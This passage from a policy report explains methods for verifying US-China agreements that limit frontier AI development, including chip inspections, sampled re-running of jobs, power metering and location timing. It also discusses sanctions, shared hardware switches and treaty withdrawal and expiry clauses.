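Experts disagree somewhat about how soon such checks could work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that most methods needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often substitute for missing technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that existing hardware was enough to verify some agreements, while others needed major investment. It concluded that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

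On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by researchers from China and Western countries. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and stress that they vary in maturity. The names suggest a division by what the checking party relies on, which may be people with access, evidence about the computation, or equipment. The main methods in the earlier studies fit under these headings:

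| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight:** inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site holds, and that they stay there | The site's layout and security | Usable now |
| **Oversight:** interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation, including secret sites | Whatever the person knows | Usable now, but nobody can count on a whistleblower |
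| **Proof:** re-running declared work | That a sample of jobs matched the owner's description | Code, data and model weights, unless a secure computer shields them | Pilot systems |
| **Proof:** tests inside protected chips | That an agreed test ran on the right model | Little beyond the result, if the protection holds | Works on a limited scale, probably not secure against a major state |
| **Infrastructure:** power meters | Roughly how much work the chips did | Patterns of use | Laboratory measurements, weak when used alone |
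| **Infrastructure:** slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train one large model together | Little | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| **Infrastructure:** security devices on or beside chips | Where a chip is, or what kind of work it does | A rough location, or details that the parties agree to share | Years of development |

Inspectors can count chips or confirm that they are switched off, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector in the same room needs special tools to learn what a computer is calculating. People inside a company know much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors examine how developers use models internally, protect their information and make decisions about safety. It adds that the number of qualified auditors would have to grow rapidly.

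Re-running work can reveal what a chip did without giving the inspecting country the data. *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute*, a working draft, describes the steps:

1. Devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of a group of chips.
2. The owner keeps the data and gives the other side only a hash of each record. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone alters them.
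3. The other side later picks some records at random.
4. The owner enters the original data into a secure computer, which repeats the work and reports only whether it matches the declaration.

Random checks can deter cheating without covering every job. If inspectors rerun 1 per cent of all jobs and a secret project needs 300 forbidden ones, the chance that they check none of the 300 is about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰).

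The calculation treats every mismatch as cheating, but faults and software errors also produce mismatches. If inspectors check a million jobs a day and one honest job in 100,000 produces a mismatch, they must investigate ten false alarms daily. The draft proposes an agreed procedure for settling them, since a violator could otherwise blame a malfunction. In the comments on the draft, one critic argues that requiring every job to be exactly repeatable would slow down honest work enormously. Another engineer replies that most software for running finished models already gives repeatable results. The critic accepts this but maintains that training is much harder to repeat. Both agree with the draft that the system covers only chips that inspectors know about.

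Among the infrastructure methods, power meters have the clearest test results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much hidden computation an outsider could rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computation larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. When the inspecting party could also re-run declared work under strict conditions, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9 per cent.

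That is a large improvement, but 5.9 per cent of a big data centre's computing is still a lot. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, the same share would leave room for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.5 times the ceiling in the draft agreement. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants.

Timing a chip's replies to servers around the world could also show roughly where it is. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 km of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues still expected secure versions of such devices to take two to five years and knew of no significant recent progress. Until then, they would rely on inspectors.

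*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes two systems at the pilot stage. Amodo is building one, which records and repeats work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs the other, a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. The article gives no results for either system, and the companies building them have an incentive to be optimistic.

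A third pilot, by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, used confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted so that its operator cannot read it. Lawfare argues that this approach could work at scale today. That may be true for a company and a friendly regulator, but two rival states would be a harder test, because either might assign its best engineers to breaking the protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the versions it examined could not yet protect a job spread over several chips, such as frontier training.

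### What happens after a violation

Good detection does not make up for a weak penalty. Suppose a secret lead is worth 10 units to a government, which keeps the lead even if others find out. If the penalty is 5 units, the government will cheat even when detection is certain. If the penalty is 20 units, a chance of detection above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse detection but leave the response to others, as does much of the engineering work.

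**Sanctions** are familiar and adjustable, but they usually work slowly, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They would also hurt the countries imposing them if the violator were the United States or China.

**Refusing to supply chips** works best against countries that have few. A country with a large stock could carry on for some time. If a quarter of its chips wore out each year, it would still have three-quarters after 12 months, and in Gan's model a violator may need less time than that to catch up. China also makes some of its own AI chips.

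**Shared control of hardware** could act much faster. Scher and colleagues mention switches that disable a rival's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licences. A violator would lose its computing power at once, without a vote or a war. But governments would have to trust these devices with data centres that their economies depend on, and a hacker, a false alarm or a quarrel over Taiwan could set them off. Switches also deter only if a country that has lost its chips can still disable its rival's. Otherwise each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

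**Matching defection** means resuming development if the other side does. It needs no new institution, and a government can threaten it without anyone else's permission. But as in Gan's model, the threat is weak if restarting takes too long or would set off too dangerous a race.

The draft agreement also permits military force as a last resort, and members are expected not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. A nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked would be unlikely to honour that clause.

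Sceptics object that nobody can punish the strongest states, which matter most. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, largely accepts this. Unless the parties hold the keys to one another's chips, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation would matter more if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, but Finke is unsure they would.

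Supporters of an agreement can answer that a state needs no threat of punishment to comply if it believes that winning the race would also destroy it. Scher and colleagues rely on this argument when they call the incentive to cheat illusory. In the game-theory models, however, the argument holds only when governments see the danger as very large and expect their rivals to hold back too. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent may well still see an incentive to cheat.

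Even if no one else can punish the United States and China, they can punish each other. Each could respond to a violation by resuming its own programme or by refusing to sell something the other wants. This may be enough to sustain an agreement between two cautious governments, but it would not reassure a third country, which would suffer from a renewed race without being able to stop it. Shared switches would provide a stronger penalty, but they are the least developed option.

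### When to relax the limits

Governments will be reluctant to accept limits if they cannot tell when the limits will end. Finke examined earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that sets a condition for ending once its purpose is achieved. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

A good condition for relaxing the limits would track the real danger and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. A fixed period, such as five years, is easy to verify but does not measure safety. Developers who expected the limits to expire could also spend the last year preparing to advance rapidly once they did. A period without AI accidents would be a better measure of safety, but it would reflect only the permitted models, not the stronger ones that would follow. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately. Progress in safety research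 is the most relevant measure and the hardest to define, because experts do not agree on what would be sufficient.

Finke therefore suggests postponing the decision. The limits would take effect at once and last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

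Under Finke's version, extending the limits would need every party's consent, so any one party could let them expire by refusing. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead has no end date, and the United States and China must both agree before anyone loosens it. A government that fears a permanent ban would prefer Finke's version, and one that fears a rushed restart would prefer the draft.

Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The clause is meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. Under the 12-month notice period in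 the draft by Scher and colleagues, the outside country could have been training models for eight months before the member was free to respond.

A four-month notice period is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile for 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. The figure depends on how fast builders work and on the assumption that members get no advance warning of an outsider's chips. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.
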